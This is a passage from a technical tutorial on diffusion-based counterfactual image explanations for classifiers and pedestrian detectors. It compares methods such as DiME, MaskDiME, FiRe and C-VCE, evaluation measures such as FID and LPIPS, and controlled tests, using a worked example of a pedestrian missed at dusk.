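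Even with a cleaner input, steering with an ordinary classifier changed the label but left the pictures looking almost the same, much as in an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, whose gradients correspond better to visible features. The program takes the second classifier's gradient and, if necessary, rotates it toward the tested classifier's gradient until the two are within a fixed angle. If the limit were 30° and the gradients were 80° apart, the program would rotate the second classifier's gradient by 50°. As long as the limit is below 90°, a small step in the resulting direction still raises the tested classifier's probability for the target label.

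An image edited with DVCE reflects both the classifier being explained and a second classifier. DVCE can show that giving another dog a golden retriever's coat would change its label, but the second classifier may be the reason the edit changed the coat rather than some other feature. To explain a missed pedestrian, the method would also need a detector trained to resist adversarial examples.

One-step estimates may also cause problems with small objects. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide could easily blur into the road in an early estimate, leaving the detector with no candidate box there and no score to follow. Starting with less noise would help, but it would permit only smaller changes.

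### Confining the edit to a region

Neither of these methods stops the changes from spreading across the image. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. With so many changes, anyone looking for the reason the label changed could pick whichever one they already suspected.

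Their remedy is to fix a region R in advance and leave everything else alone. With R equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside, a variant x′ has to meet two conditions:

(1 − R) · x′ = (1 − R) · x  and  f(x′) = y

The first condition keeps every pixel outside the region unchanged, as in ordinary inpainting. The second requires the tested model f to give the target output y for the edited image.

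The generator, an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, learns from pairs of complete and partly masked photographs. It starts from the masked photograph instead of pure noise, so the tested classifier always receives intact surroundings. Simply adding the classifier's gradient still worked badly, with an FID of 46.4 (lower is better) in a test that turned zebras into sorrel horses on about 2,000 images. Using a one-step estimate of the clean image lowered the FID to 27.5, and smoothing the gradients over successive steps lowered it to 23.1. Scaling all gradients by the size of the first one gave 20.2. Starting from a partly noised copy of the original region, which preserved some of its content, gave 16.1.

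A program can choose the region from a saliency map by adding up the influence of the pixels in each small square and keeping the squares with the highest totals. A user can also type the name of an object and let a segmentation model outline it, or paint the region by hand. With automatic regions covering a tenth of the picture, the method changed 94.7% of labels between zebra and sorrel, and all labels between two pairs of cat classes. DVCE changed 57.8% of the zebra and sorrel labels.

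One example is quite similar to a missed pedestrian. A photograph showed both a volcano and a seashore, and the classifier labeled it a volcano. The program could repaint only the seashore, and the label changed after the program made the water a lighter blue and added shapes like stones. These changes give some idea of which features the classifier needed to detect the seashore that was already there.

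Sobieski and colleagues say that such a constraint lets people state with certainty which part of the picture the new prediction rests on. The constraint does establish where the change was made, but colour, texture and shape may all change together inside the region, so, as with heat maps, it can be unclear which of them mattered. The results with arbitrary regions are a stronger reason for caution. In one test, they paired photographs at random with irregular masks covering 10–20% of the picture, and the method still changed between 87.6% and 96.9% of labels. They present this as a sign of versatility, but it also means that a guided generator can change the label by editing almost any part of the picture. Changing the label by editing one region is therefore weak evidence that the region's original content caused the error.

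According to the paper, its explanations don't reveal interactions between objects, and there are no correct answers to check them against. The classifier's label for one image changed from cat to tiger when the program edited only the paws, and also when it edited only the snout, so even a clean local edit may be just one of several that would change the label.

### Masks that follow the classifier

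A fixed region has to be right from the start. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, let the region move. At each denoising step, the program calculates how strongly each pixel affects the classification loss and keeps the top 5% or 10% of pixels, slightly enlarged, as a mask M. The update is then

zₜ₋₁ = M · (guided step) + (1 − M) · (original photograph with noise for step t − 1)

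A second, smaller mask decides which changes appear in the clean estimate that goes to the classifier. The method reuses DiME's generators and needs no further training. It replaces DiME's repeated denoising with the one-step estimate, and Guo and colleagues measured what each change did to smiles on CelebA:

| Version | Labels changed | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 |
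| One-step estimate instead of full denoising | 55.2% | 95.76 |
| The same, with guidance eight times as strong | 100% | 15.94 |
| The same, with a fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| The same, with both moving masks | 100% | 0.71 |

The shortcut alone ruins the pictures. Stronger guidance makes them much more realistic and changes every label, but visible flaws remain, and the FID is still about five times DiME's. Only the moving masks bring it below DiME's. Part of the gain from masks is automatic because they keep original pixels, which look real. Guo and colleagues mention this bias.

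Making 1,000 variants was more than 30 times faster than with DiME and about 2.5 times faster than with FastDiME. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) introduced FastDiME, which had already replaced the full denoising with one-step estimates.

MaskDiME was tested on street photographs from BDD100K and BDD-OIA, the collections that STEEX and OCTET also used. The classifier chose between driving forward and slowing down. MaskDiME changed the classifier's output for every image, compared with 90.5% and 91.7% for DiME. ACE, an older two-stage method, makes an adversarial example and then uses a diffusion model to turn the adversarial pattern into visible changes. It changed the output for at least 99.9% of images and had better FID scores than MaskDiME. MaskDiME's examples include traffic lights that change colour more clearly than ACE's do, so the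 method can edit at least some small objects in a street.

These masks could mislead someone studying a missed pedestrian. A tenth of a 640-by-480 photograph is 30,720 pixels, almost eight times the area of a 40-by-100-pixel box, so the mask would have to cover a much smaller share. But a small mask can't turn dusk into day. The program also places the mask where small changes to single pixels have the most effect. If a miss is overdetermined, as detector B's is, the program could therefore put the mask in an irrelevant place, for the same reason that OCTET's search could stall. Guo and colleagues found that gradients were already noisy enough to misplace masks on ImageNet.

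### Repeated edits at one noise level

DiME and MaskDiME move steadily from a noisy picture to a clean one. They can make large changes only early on, before they have much control over where those changes go. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by staying at one noise level. It mixes 60% photograph with 40% noise and improves that mixture up to 15 times. After each update, a network predicts the clean picture in one step. This prediction is better than DVCE's estimate because the network was trained to produce clean pictures directly.

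Once a region has entered the mask, it stays editable in the noisy picture, so a half-finished change doesn't get lost. A separate mask with soft edges limits what appears in the clean picture. The strength of the guidance after the first update is

ηₖ = η · k ÷ (K − 1) · (0.85 − p) ÷ 0.85

where k is the number of the update, counting from 0, K is the maximum of 15, η is 0.02 and p is the target's current probability. At k = 7 with p = 0.51, the strength is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.004. It grows as the updates go on and shrinks as p approaches 0.85, where the program stops.

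Stopping early matters for an explanation because any edits made after the outcome changes are unnecessary. On larger celebrity portraits, FiRe without early stopping changed an average of 1.42 facial attributes that should have stayed the same, compared with 1.22 for the full method. For a detector, the natural stopping point would be the threshold, which is 0.50 in the dusk example.

FiRe's results also depended on the noise level. Halving the noise reduced the share of labels changed from 99.9% to 87.3%. Increasing it by 50% kept the share at 99.9% but raised the FID from 1.98 to 8.14. The method made 1,000 small portraits in 6.37 minutes, about a third of MaskDiME's time. Its tests covered faces and the removal of pacemakers from chest X-rays, but not street scenes. Each new kind of picture requires a new generator, which took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours to train on four graphics processors.

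Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, edit compressed pictures instead of pixels and report that their method runs 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME on faces. They also measured how often the classifier's push opposes the direction in which the generator is moving. These conflicts were frequent in all five tasks, on faces and animals, and became more common towards the end of the edit. Removing the opposing part of the push completely reduced the share of labels changed on a smile task from 99.6% to 95.6%, while keeping all of it made the pictures less realistic, which shows a trade-off between changing the outcome and staying plausible within a single edit.

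Compressing and rebuilding a photograph slightly alters pixels that nobody meant to edit, which matters when the pedestrian is small. To undo these changes, CLEAR copies the original pixels back outside the mask at the end.

### Editing without gradients, or by name

Many engineers can run a detector but can't get its gradients, for instance because a supplier delivers it as a sealed component. TIME, which the DiME team published in 2024, needs only images and the tested model's labels for them. It uses these to learn new "words" for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Each word is a list of numbers that represents either the general look of the dataset or one of the labels. To make a variant, the program inverts the photograph using the word for its current label, then generates it again using the word for the target label.

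In Guo and colleagues' comparison on the forward-or-slow-down task, TIME changed 81.8% of outputs, with an FID of 51.5 against MaskDiME's 3.19. Doing without gradients clearly hurt TIME's results there. For pedestrians, TIME would have to learn one word from people the detector missed and another from people it found. Its variants would then show how found people typically differ from missed ones, which may not explain why the detector missed this particular person.

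V-CECE, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, also works without access to the classifier's internals. It makes a series of edits to named concepts with a ready-made diffusion editor and needs no training. Its evaluation with people showed a gap between the concepts that changed a classifier's output and those that people reason with. In the dusk scene, an edit that seems the obvious fix to an engineer, such as showing the pedestrian's shins, may therefore leave the score at 0.31.

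C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, builds the named concepts into the generator. During training, the network learns to predict labels such as "smiling" and "young" at its narrowest layer and to draw the picture from them. A user can then overwrite a label. The program estimates the noise once with the new labels c′ and once with the labels the network infers for itself, and exaggerates the difference:

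ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(zₜ, c′) − w · ε(zₜ)

With w = 3, estimates of 0.30 with the new label and 0.20 without it would combine to give 4 × 0.30 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.60. A mask based on a classifier's gradient keeps the rest of the picture in place. On CelebA, C-VCE changed 97.9% of smile labels, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE for compressed pictures. But C-VCE's edited pictures were about a third closer to the originals in pixel distance.

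When used to add beards to women, C-VCE changed only 1.3% of labels, whereas the DVCE version changed 74.8%, because pictures of bearded women are rare in CelebA. Oueslati and colleagues count C-VCE's low rate as faithfulness to the data, since the forced beards looked pasted on. For missed pedestrians it would be a serious drawback, because engineers most need to vary rare scenes. Concepts that occur together in the data also change together. When the researchers changed a face from female to male, the hair stayed long but the make-up disappeared. Similarly, a generator trained on street scenes might remove someone's winter coat when used to change the scene to daylight.

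It is also unclear which model C-VCE explains, since the labels that guide the image generation belong to the generator. With an existing detector, C-VCE would edit photographs to match named conditions, and the detector would only score the results. That might suit the dusk scene well, but someone would first have to label thousands of street photographs for coat colour, stance and hidden limbs.

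The methods differ a good deal in what they require:

| Method | Gradients of the tested model | Training data or extra models | Mask | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | Yes | Generator for this kind of picture | None | None |
| DVCE | Yes | The same, plus a robust classifier | None | None |
| Sobieski and colleagues | Yes | Inpainting generator | Automatic, from an object's name, or hand-drawn | Optional, to find the object |
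| MaskDiME | Yes | Same generator as DiME | Automatic, at every step | None |
| FiRe | Yes | One-step generator for this kind of picture | Automatic, at every step | None |
| TIME | No | Pictures with the tested model's labels | None | Learned "words" |
| V-CECE | No | Ready-made editor | Not needed from the user | Names of concepts |
| C-VCE | Only for the mask | Pictures with concept labels | Automatic, at every step | Fixed list of concepts |

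### Taking the parked car out of the dusk photograph

Two of the seven suspects involve the parked car, which hides the shins and whose edges run into the pedestrian's. An engineer can test them with an inpainting model that follows written instructions, and needs only the detector's output:

1. **Draw the mask.** It covers the car, its shadow and its reflection on the road, but none of the visible pedestrian. If the car takes up 180 by 90 pixels, this is a little over 5% of the photograph. Sobieski and colleagues' generator coped with masks of up to about 40%.
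2. **Describe the missing content.** Without a description, the model may leave out the shins. The instruction might ask for "a street at dusk, with the lower legs and shoes of a person standing with legs together, in dark trousers". It should repeat every condition that isn't under test.
3. **Make several versions.** Denoising involves chance, so each run paints different legs and a different road.
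4. **Restore the surroundings.** The program copies the original pixels back outside the mask. Otherwise, the coat or the face may have changed slightly as well.
5. **Inspect the pictures before running the detector.** The engineer discards any with separated legs, pale trousers or a brighter road. Doing this first prevents the scores from influencing the choice.
6. **Redraw the true box and run the detector.** The box now has to include the shins.

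To separate the two suspects, the engineer repeats the procedure with a low wall in place of the car, which keeps the shins hidden. Another set repaints a similar car in the same place, as a control edit that shows how much repainting alone affects the score. Suppose five versions of each give these invented scores:

| Content of the masked region | Scores | Versions in which the detector finds the pedestrian |
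|---|---|---|
| A similar car | 0.29 to 0.34 | 0 of 5 |
| A low wall, shins hidden | 0.32 to 0.37 | 0 of 5 |
| Open road, shins visible | 0.47 to 0.58 | 4 of 5 |

Replacing the car with a wall barely helps, so the car's particular edges probably matter little. Showing the shins raises the score by about 0.2, far more than repainting does. The version that scored 0.47 is worth checking, because its trousers may be nearly as dark as the road. If so, the shins help only when they stand out from the background, and the clothing may still be part of why the classifier missed the pedestrian.

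These pictures were deliberately chosen without using the detector. If its gradient had guided the inpainting, the program would have searched for whatever content scores best, perhaps bare legs and white shoes, and might have reached 0.75. This would show that some content in that place is enough to get the pedestrian detected. It would be poor evidence about the hidden shins, because guided inpainting changed many labels even when the masks were placed at random. Guidance is more useful when the engineer has no possible causes left to test and needs the program to suggest one, which separate unguided edits can then test.

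## How to tell whether a generated variant is realistic, close and faithful

In the inpainting example, the engineer looked at every picture and discarded the bad ones before running the detector. Researchers who make thousands of variants can't do that, so they use automatic measures of how often a method works, how real its pictures look and how much they differ from the originals. Most of these measures describe a method's average output, and a method can score well on all of them and still produce some misleading variants. To explain a single miss, an engineer also needs control edits like the repainted car.

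### What the usual measures leave out

The flip rate counts an adversarial example as a success. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) uses a stricter count. Bender and Morik train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, and accept a flip only if both classifiers give the target label. An adversarial pattern often depends on one classifier's exact weights, so it should rarely fool the second. ACE, which had changed at least 99.9% of outputs on driving scenes, scored 26.5% under this count on hair colour in portraits and 0% on the brightness of a small square. These scores aren't directly comparable with the driving result, because the tasks differ and Bender and Morik deliberately trained their classifiers on misleading data. Still, another method reached 92% on the same portraits, so a high score is possible under the stricter count.

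*Looking in the mirror* (2025) describes an easier check, which is to blur the variant slightly and run the classifier again. A large drop in the flip rate suggests that the changes were adversarial. But if the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide, the blur may also erase the shins, so an engineer should also blur a few ordinary detected pedestrians and see how much their scores fall.

Realism usually means a low Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A network called Inception-v3, which learned to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, turns each image into a list of numbers. The program summarises each set by the means μ of these numbers and their covariances Σ (how widely they spread and how they vary together):

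FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

The subscript r marks the real images, g marks the generated ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one number per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the generated ones have a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the FID is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

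One picture has no spread, so FID can't show whether a particular variant of the dusk street is realistic. It is a rough measure even for large sets:

- The score depends on the number of images and is biased differently for different generators, which can reverse a ranking, according to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026).
- Resizing the same images in another way can shift it by several points, as *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) notes.
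- Recognition networks learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, which people notice. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) considers this a basic mismatch.
- On faces and other images unlike ImageNet's, FID can be misleading, a problem that *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews. Crowded streets may well be another such case.

Counterfactual images share most of their pixels with the originals, which biases the FID between the two sets downwards. To reduce this bias, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), the paper that introduced ACE, splits the photographs into two halves, makes variants of one half and compares them with the other. On driving scenes, the ordinary FID was 2.09 for ACE and 13.70 for DiME, but the split scores were 22.13 and 26.06. Part of the rise is unavoidable because two sets of different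 photographs never match exactly, but ACE's lead also shrank from 11.61 to 3.93. In one test on the age of faces, a version of ACE had a better FID than DiME (16.4 against 18.7) but a slightly worse split score (28.2 against 27.8).

Closeness is easier to measure for a single variant. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) explains that LPIPS compares two images patch by patch, using the activations of a pretrained network. But LPIPS averages over the whole picture, so a generator could replace a small pedestrian with someone else and hardly affect the score. Zemni and colleagues add that LPIPS gives disproportionate weight to structural changes, such as a car that has moved. LPIPS and FID both rely on neural networks that adversarial patterns might affect. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports versions that use more robust networks.

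For portraits, researchers also count changed attributes. A separate network checks for 40 attributes, such as a beard or glasses, before and after the edit. When the target was a smile, STEEX changed 5.27 of them on average and one version of ACE changed 1.56. This count matters because unnecessary changes lead people to believe that the classifier relies on them, as *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) points out. Street scenes have no standard list of attributes. Papers on driving instead report the overall similarity between two images, which doesn't reveal which objects changed. For the dusk pedestrian, an engineer can count by hand how many of the seven suspected causes differ.

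### How OCTET's scores depend on one setting

Zemni and colleagues plotted FID against LPIPS for OCTET, a style-only version of OCTET and STEEX at several values of λ, the weight on the penalty for distance from the query, and labelled each point with its flip rate. A larger λ keeps scenes closer to the query but flips fewer decisions. The flip rates run from 80.1% to 100% for "left" and from 90.3% to 100% for "forward", and one point for "right" is as low as 44.1%. Because the user's choice of λ can make a method look reliable or unreliable, a flip rate means little without the FID and LPIPS at the same setting.

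The points lie roughly between 54 and 62 on FID and between 0.40 and 0.50 on LPIPS. Most of that distance seems unrelated to the edits. In their supplement, Zemni and colleagues report an FID of 53.3 and an LPIPS of 0.423 for OCTET's plain copies, before any search. Samadi and colleagues report 54.95 and 0.422 for its finished counterfactual images, at a setting that flipped 96.1% of outputs. The two sets of photographs may differ, but the edit appears to add very little to either score. OCTET's LPIPS mainly measures how badly its generator copies a street. Comparing the variant with the copy would show the size of the edit.

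One of the three qualities can also improve while another worsens. When Zemni and colleagues removed the LPIPS term from the inversion, the copies' LPIPS worsened from 0.423 to 0.562, but their FID improved from 53.3 to 50.2 and the share that kept the classifier's original output rose from 91.3% to 92.8%. By these measures, the copies were less like their originals but more like real streets, and the classifier's output changed about as often as before. The measures tend to agree more when whole methods are compared. In *Looking in the mirror*, pixel distance, LPIPS and FID ranked the methods similarly, and methods with high flip rates commonly produced images farther from the originals. Good scores on all three distances are therefore not independent evidence.

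### Realistic pixels in an impossible scene

A sharp, well-lit picture can still show something that no camera would record. Scale is the easiest fault to check. On a flat road, the horizon crosses every standing person at the height of the camera. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road, then

person's height = 1.5 m × (height in pixels ÷ pixels from the feet up to the horizon)

A figure 100 pixels tall whose feet are 88 pixels below the horizon is 1.70 metres tall. If a generator places the same figure with its feet only 44 pixels below the horizon, the person becomes 3.4 metres tall. A detector may have learned how large people usually are at each height in the picture, so it might respond to this error rather than to the coat or the light that the engineer meant to test. Other common signs of an unrealistic image are shadows that point in different directions and a shop window that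 still reflects a car that has been removed.

Some scenes are possible but too rare to matter. The detector might well find the dusk pedestrian if they wore a suit covered with mirrors, but knowing this would not help anyone decide what to fix. How rare is too rare depends on who uses the road, so it can't be determined by measuring the image. Resemblance to the training photographs is a poor substitute, as the earlier example of the wheelchair user in sleet shows.

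### What the generator can draw, and what it changes along the way

A generator learns which pictures are likely from its training data, so that data limits the foils it can produce. The ACE paper trained its street generator on 10,000 photographs from BDD100k, and perhaps very few of them show a person at dusk right behind a parked car. If a search with such a generator fails, the detector may be insensitive to the change, or the generator may be unable to draw it. The engineer can find out which by trying to generate the foil directly, without guidance from the detector, and looking at the result. C-VCE had trouble with bearded women because its generator had this kind of limit.

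Other methods besides C-VCE also change features together when they occur together in the training data. Bender and Morik show an older method changing a person's eyebrows along with their hair colour. If turning dusk into noon also makes the coat paler, the engineer will attribute the effect of both changes to the light. To check for this, the engineer can compare the coat with something whose colour is known, such as a tyre. If the coat has brightened far more than the tyre, the generator has probably changed the cloth as well as the light.

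More varied data doesn't always solve the problem. In Bender and Morik's pictures of squares, a method that looked for the main directions of variation without using labels cleanly separated the brightness of the square from that of the background. But it mixed horizontal with vertical position, since a pair of diagonal directions describes position just as well as a horizontal and a vertical one. For the same reason, a generator's control for "coat colour" might also turn the pedestrian slightly, even if colour and viewing angle are unrelated in the data.

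### Copying and repainting without a real change

The simplest control asks the generator for the scene that is already there. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) derives this test from a rule of causal models called composition, which requires that setting something to the value it already has changes nothing. If F(x, a, b) is the program that edits image x from condition a to condition b, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) measures two errors as average pixel differences:

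- **Composition:** the difference between x and F(x, a, a), the scene after an edit that requests no change.
- **Reversibility:** the difference between x and F(F(x, a, b), b, a), the scene after an edit and its reversal.

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) proves that its method returns an exact copy of the original image when no change is requested, and notes that inverting a photograph and regenerating it does not guarantee this. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) observes that a program that always returns the original image would score perfectly on both tests. A third test, effectiveness, is therefore needed to check whether the requested change appears in the image.

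For a missed pedestrian, the pixel error matters less than whether the copy's score stays near 0.31.

Inpainting confines copying errors to the masked part of the photograph, but the new content there can have side effects. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) removed objects from photographs and measured how the outputs of classification and segmentation models changed. It removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because the inpainting model otherwise had to generate most of the scene. The paper also points out that the inpainting model had no information about the models under test, so it was not trained to fool them. An inpainted patch could still mislead them by accident, for example if it lacks the camera's usual grain.

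To measure such accidents, the engineer repaints the same kind of car in the same mask. In the earlier inpainting example this hardly affected the score. Suppose a different inpainting model gives these invented averages:

| Picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.31 |
| Same car regenerated | 0.42 |
| Car removed, shins visible | 0.58 |

The image with the car removed scores 0.27 higher than the original, but regenerating the car already raises the score by 0.11, which leaves 0.16 for the removal. If the effects add, removing the car from the real street would bring the score to 0.31 + 0.16 = 0.47, and the detector would still miss the pedestrian. Adding the effects as log-odds gives 0.46. Without the middle row, removing the car would seem to raise the score by the full 0.27 and solve the problem.

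The effects may not add, however. The regenerated car might raise the score because the inpainting model draws its edges too softly. The picture without the car has no such edges, so they can't have contributed to its score of 0.58, and removing the car might account for the full 0.27 increase. To check, the engineer can regenerate a similar area of bare road near the pedestrian. If this also adds about 0.11, something in the generated texture is probably affecting both pictures, and the subtraction is reasonable. If it adds nothing, the problem is probably in the new car.

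### Other seeds, detectors and observers

A generator starts from random noise, which a number called the seed determines. The ACE paper found that changing only the noise produces visibly different variants. The average LPIPS between them was 0.110 for ACE and 0.213 for DiME, which adds more noise. One picture of each kind is therefore not enough. The averages for the dusk scene might come from five seeds each:

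| Content of the mask | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Same car regenerated | 0.38, 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Car removed, shins visible | 0.49, 0.55, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66 | 0.58 |

Comparing one picture from each row could give an apparent effect of the removal anywhere from 0.03 to 0.28. The difference across all ten pictures is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.03, so a plausible range is roughly 0.10 to 0.22. Adding this range to the original 0.31 gives 0.41 to 0.53. The removal almost certainly helps, but five seeds are too few to tell whether it would be enough for the classifier to detect the pedestrian.

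A second detector helps to reveal changes that work only because of one network's particular weights. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses this check on models that predict a number. It trains another model with the same architecture and measures how far the two models' predictions for the variants differ. For the pedestrian, a second training run of the same detector is the best choice. Its scores may be on a different scale, as Feifel and colleagues' thresholds suggest, so the engineer should check whether removing the car also raises the second detector's score, not whether it reaches 0.50. If that score doesn't rise, the variant may still have exposed a real weakness that only the first detector has. A photograph of the real scene would then be the better test.

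People can judge whether a picture looks real. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), clinicians and AI researchers could hardly distinguish generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but generated cross-sectional scans were easier to spot. Realism can therefore vary with the kind of picture, and a generator that produces realistic streets in daylight may produce less realistic ones at dusk. For the pedestrian images, judges should see crops as well as whole pictures, mixed with real photographs and without the detector's scores.

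Automatic measures can't replace such judgements. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard measures with people's ratings of explanations on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and varied greatly between datasets, and combining more measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

### An order for choosing among foils

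Suppose the engineer is considering three foils for the dusk pedestrian, namely daylight, a pale coat and the street without the parked car. The following order puts the cheap checks first:

1. Write down each foil before generating anything, including the detection it should produce and the one condition it changes. This is a judgement about what the engineer expected and could act on.
2. Reject impossible scenes and those too rare to matter. Geometry settles questions of scale, but rarity is a judgement.
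3. Ask the generator for each foil without guidance from the detector. Drop any that it can't draw, or in which other suspected causes change too. Published tests show both problems, though on faces and not on pedestrians.
4. Run the detector on an unedited copy, and stop if the score has moved by more than a limit set in advance, say 0.03. Tests of OCTET and of causal image models support the check. The limit is a judgement.
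5. Make at least five versions of each foil and five of its matched control, and discard faulty pictures before seeing any scores. For daylight, which changes the whole picture, the control is the whole street regenerated at dusk. Experiments with ACE and DiME show why several seeds are necessary, but the number five is a judgement, and the matched control is ordinary experimental practice.
6. Subtract the control's average from the foil's, and drop foils whose remaining effect could easily be due to the seeds. This is arithmetic, but it assumes that the effects add.
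7. Repeat the comparison on a second training run of the detector. Published tests support this for classifiers and for models that predict numbers.
8. Among the foils that remain, prefer the one that changes the fewest named conditions, and use LPIPS only to break ties. This is a judgement, which the weak match between automatic measures and people's ratings makes more reasonable.
9. If possible, stage the chosen foil in a real street. The ACE paper did this for a face classifier whose counterfactual images suggested that frowning makes people look old. The researchers photographed one person before and after a frown, and the label changed from "young" to "old". That is a single case, but photographing a volunteer at dusk with and without a parked car would take the generator out of the comparison entirely.

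## Tests that vary one factor across many scenes

Suppose the detector finds the dusk pedestrian once the parked car is gone. The engineer still needs to know how many other misses removing parked cars would prevent. Comparing miss rates between groups of recorded photographs is an easy way to estimate this, but it can mislead. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, tested a detector on videos of real crossings. For fully visible pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, the log-average miss rate was 46.78% overall but 39.30% in snow. Snow probably doesn't make small pedestrians easier to detect. The videos came from only five places, so the snowy ones may well have differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of one factor, researchers have to change only that factor in each of many scenes.

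### Scenes built in a computer

If a scene exists as a 3D model, rendering software can draw it again with one setting changed. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that uses this method to test any vision model. The user supplies 3D objects and surroundings and lists the factors to vary, such as viewing angle, distance, background, surface texture, occlusion or time of day. The tool draws many combinations, runs the vision model on each and records the output with the settings. With a suitable 3D person, an engineer could separately change the coat, the stance and whether the shins are hidden, which neither STEEX nor OCTET allows.

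The tool supports detectors, but the main experiments used ResNet-18, a whole-image classifier trained on ImageNet, and 3D models from 16 classes of everyday object. Average accuracy with a grey pier in the background was a fifth of what it was with a factory yard. The researchers also rendered a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. The classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains behind the mug and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are more common. It made more errors when the background contained more edges, so clutter seems to have mattered more than whether a mug belonged there. This gives some support to the suspicion about the post and the shop window, but we can't use a mug to measure how much they lower a pedestrian's score.

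The classifier was less accurate when the inside of the rendered mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues tested whether the mug's contents mattered by filling it with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same label for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and it was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. One person went from the idea to the result in less than a day.

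The results of such tests depend heavily on the 3D models. On a plain white background, the classifier recognised the rendered mug 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet photographs of mugs. It recognised the rendered bowl, on the same background, 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for photographs of bowls. A finding about one rendered mug may therefore not apply to mugs in general, and a pedestrian test would need many 3D models of people with different builds and clothes.

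### One kind of edit applied to many photographs

Researchers can also start from real photographs and let a program edit them. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, do this through captions:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph.
2. A language model changes one thing in the caption, which can be the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the medium (a photograph becomes a sculpture, for example). It leaves the words for the correct label alone.
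3. A diffusion editor redraws the photograph to fit the new caption.
4. Automatic checks discard edits that would change the correct label and pictures that don't fit the caption.

They used 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on the surroundings, and made about 780 variants. In one photograph, they replaced the huskies pulling a sled with schnauzers, and a classifier no longer recognised the dog sled. As a control, they also had the program redraw the photographs without any change. Four classifiers gave the correct label this often:

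| Classifier | Original photographs | Redrawn, no change | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 79.00% |
| ConvNext | 85.42% | 85.24% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 48.27% |

Redrawing alone hardly changed accuracy, so the drops of 4 to 8 percentage points are unlikely to come from copying errors. Copying may work less well for a pedestrian 50 pixels tall.

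The results for single factors are less certain. Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence the most. But when 15 people rated a sample of 50 variants, background edits received the lowest score for showing the requested change, 3.3 out of 5, because the edits sometimes altered the wrong region. Other edits changed more than the requested factor. For example, turning a woman into a lifeguard also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Prabhu and colleagues also measured the size of each change in confidence but ignored its direction, so random rises and falls add up instead of cancelling out.

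The checks also affect which photographs remain in the test. For pedestrians, the editor would probably fail most often on small, dark figures, and the checks would remove those variants. The test would then estimate the effect of a pale coat mostly on people who were already easy to see.

### Estimating an effect from matched pairs

Suppose an engineer renders 200 dusk streets twice each, once with the pedestrian in a dark coat and once in a pale one. The following counts are invented:

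| | Found in pale coat | Missed in pale coat |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in dark coat** | 136 | 10 |
| **Missed in dark coat** | 30 | 24 |

The detector misses 54 of 200 people in dark coats (27%) and 34 of 200 in pale coats (17%), so the dark coat raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points. The same figure comes from the 40 scenes in which the outcome changed: (30 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0.10. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of scenes that changed in each direction and *n* is the number of pairs, then

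standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here this is √38 ÷ 200, or about 3.1 points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 4 to 16 points. If the engineer had used one set of 200 streets for dark coats and a different set for pale coats, the standard error would have been 4.1 points. Matching the precision of the pairs would take about 356 streets for each coat. (The formula assumes independent pairs, so several pedestrians in one street should not count as separate scenes.)

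The counts also show that a change that fixes a miss in one scene may not work in another. With a pale coat, the detector finds only 30 of the 54 people it missed in dark coats. In ten other streets, it detects the person in a dark coat but misses them in a pale one, perhaps because the wall behind them is also pale. An engineer who tested only one of those ten streets would conclude that people in dark coats are easier to detect.

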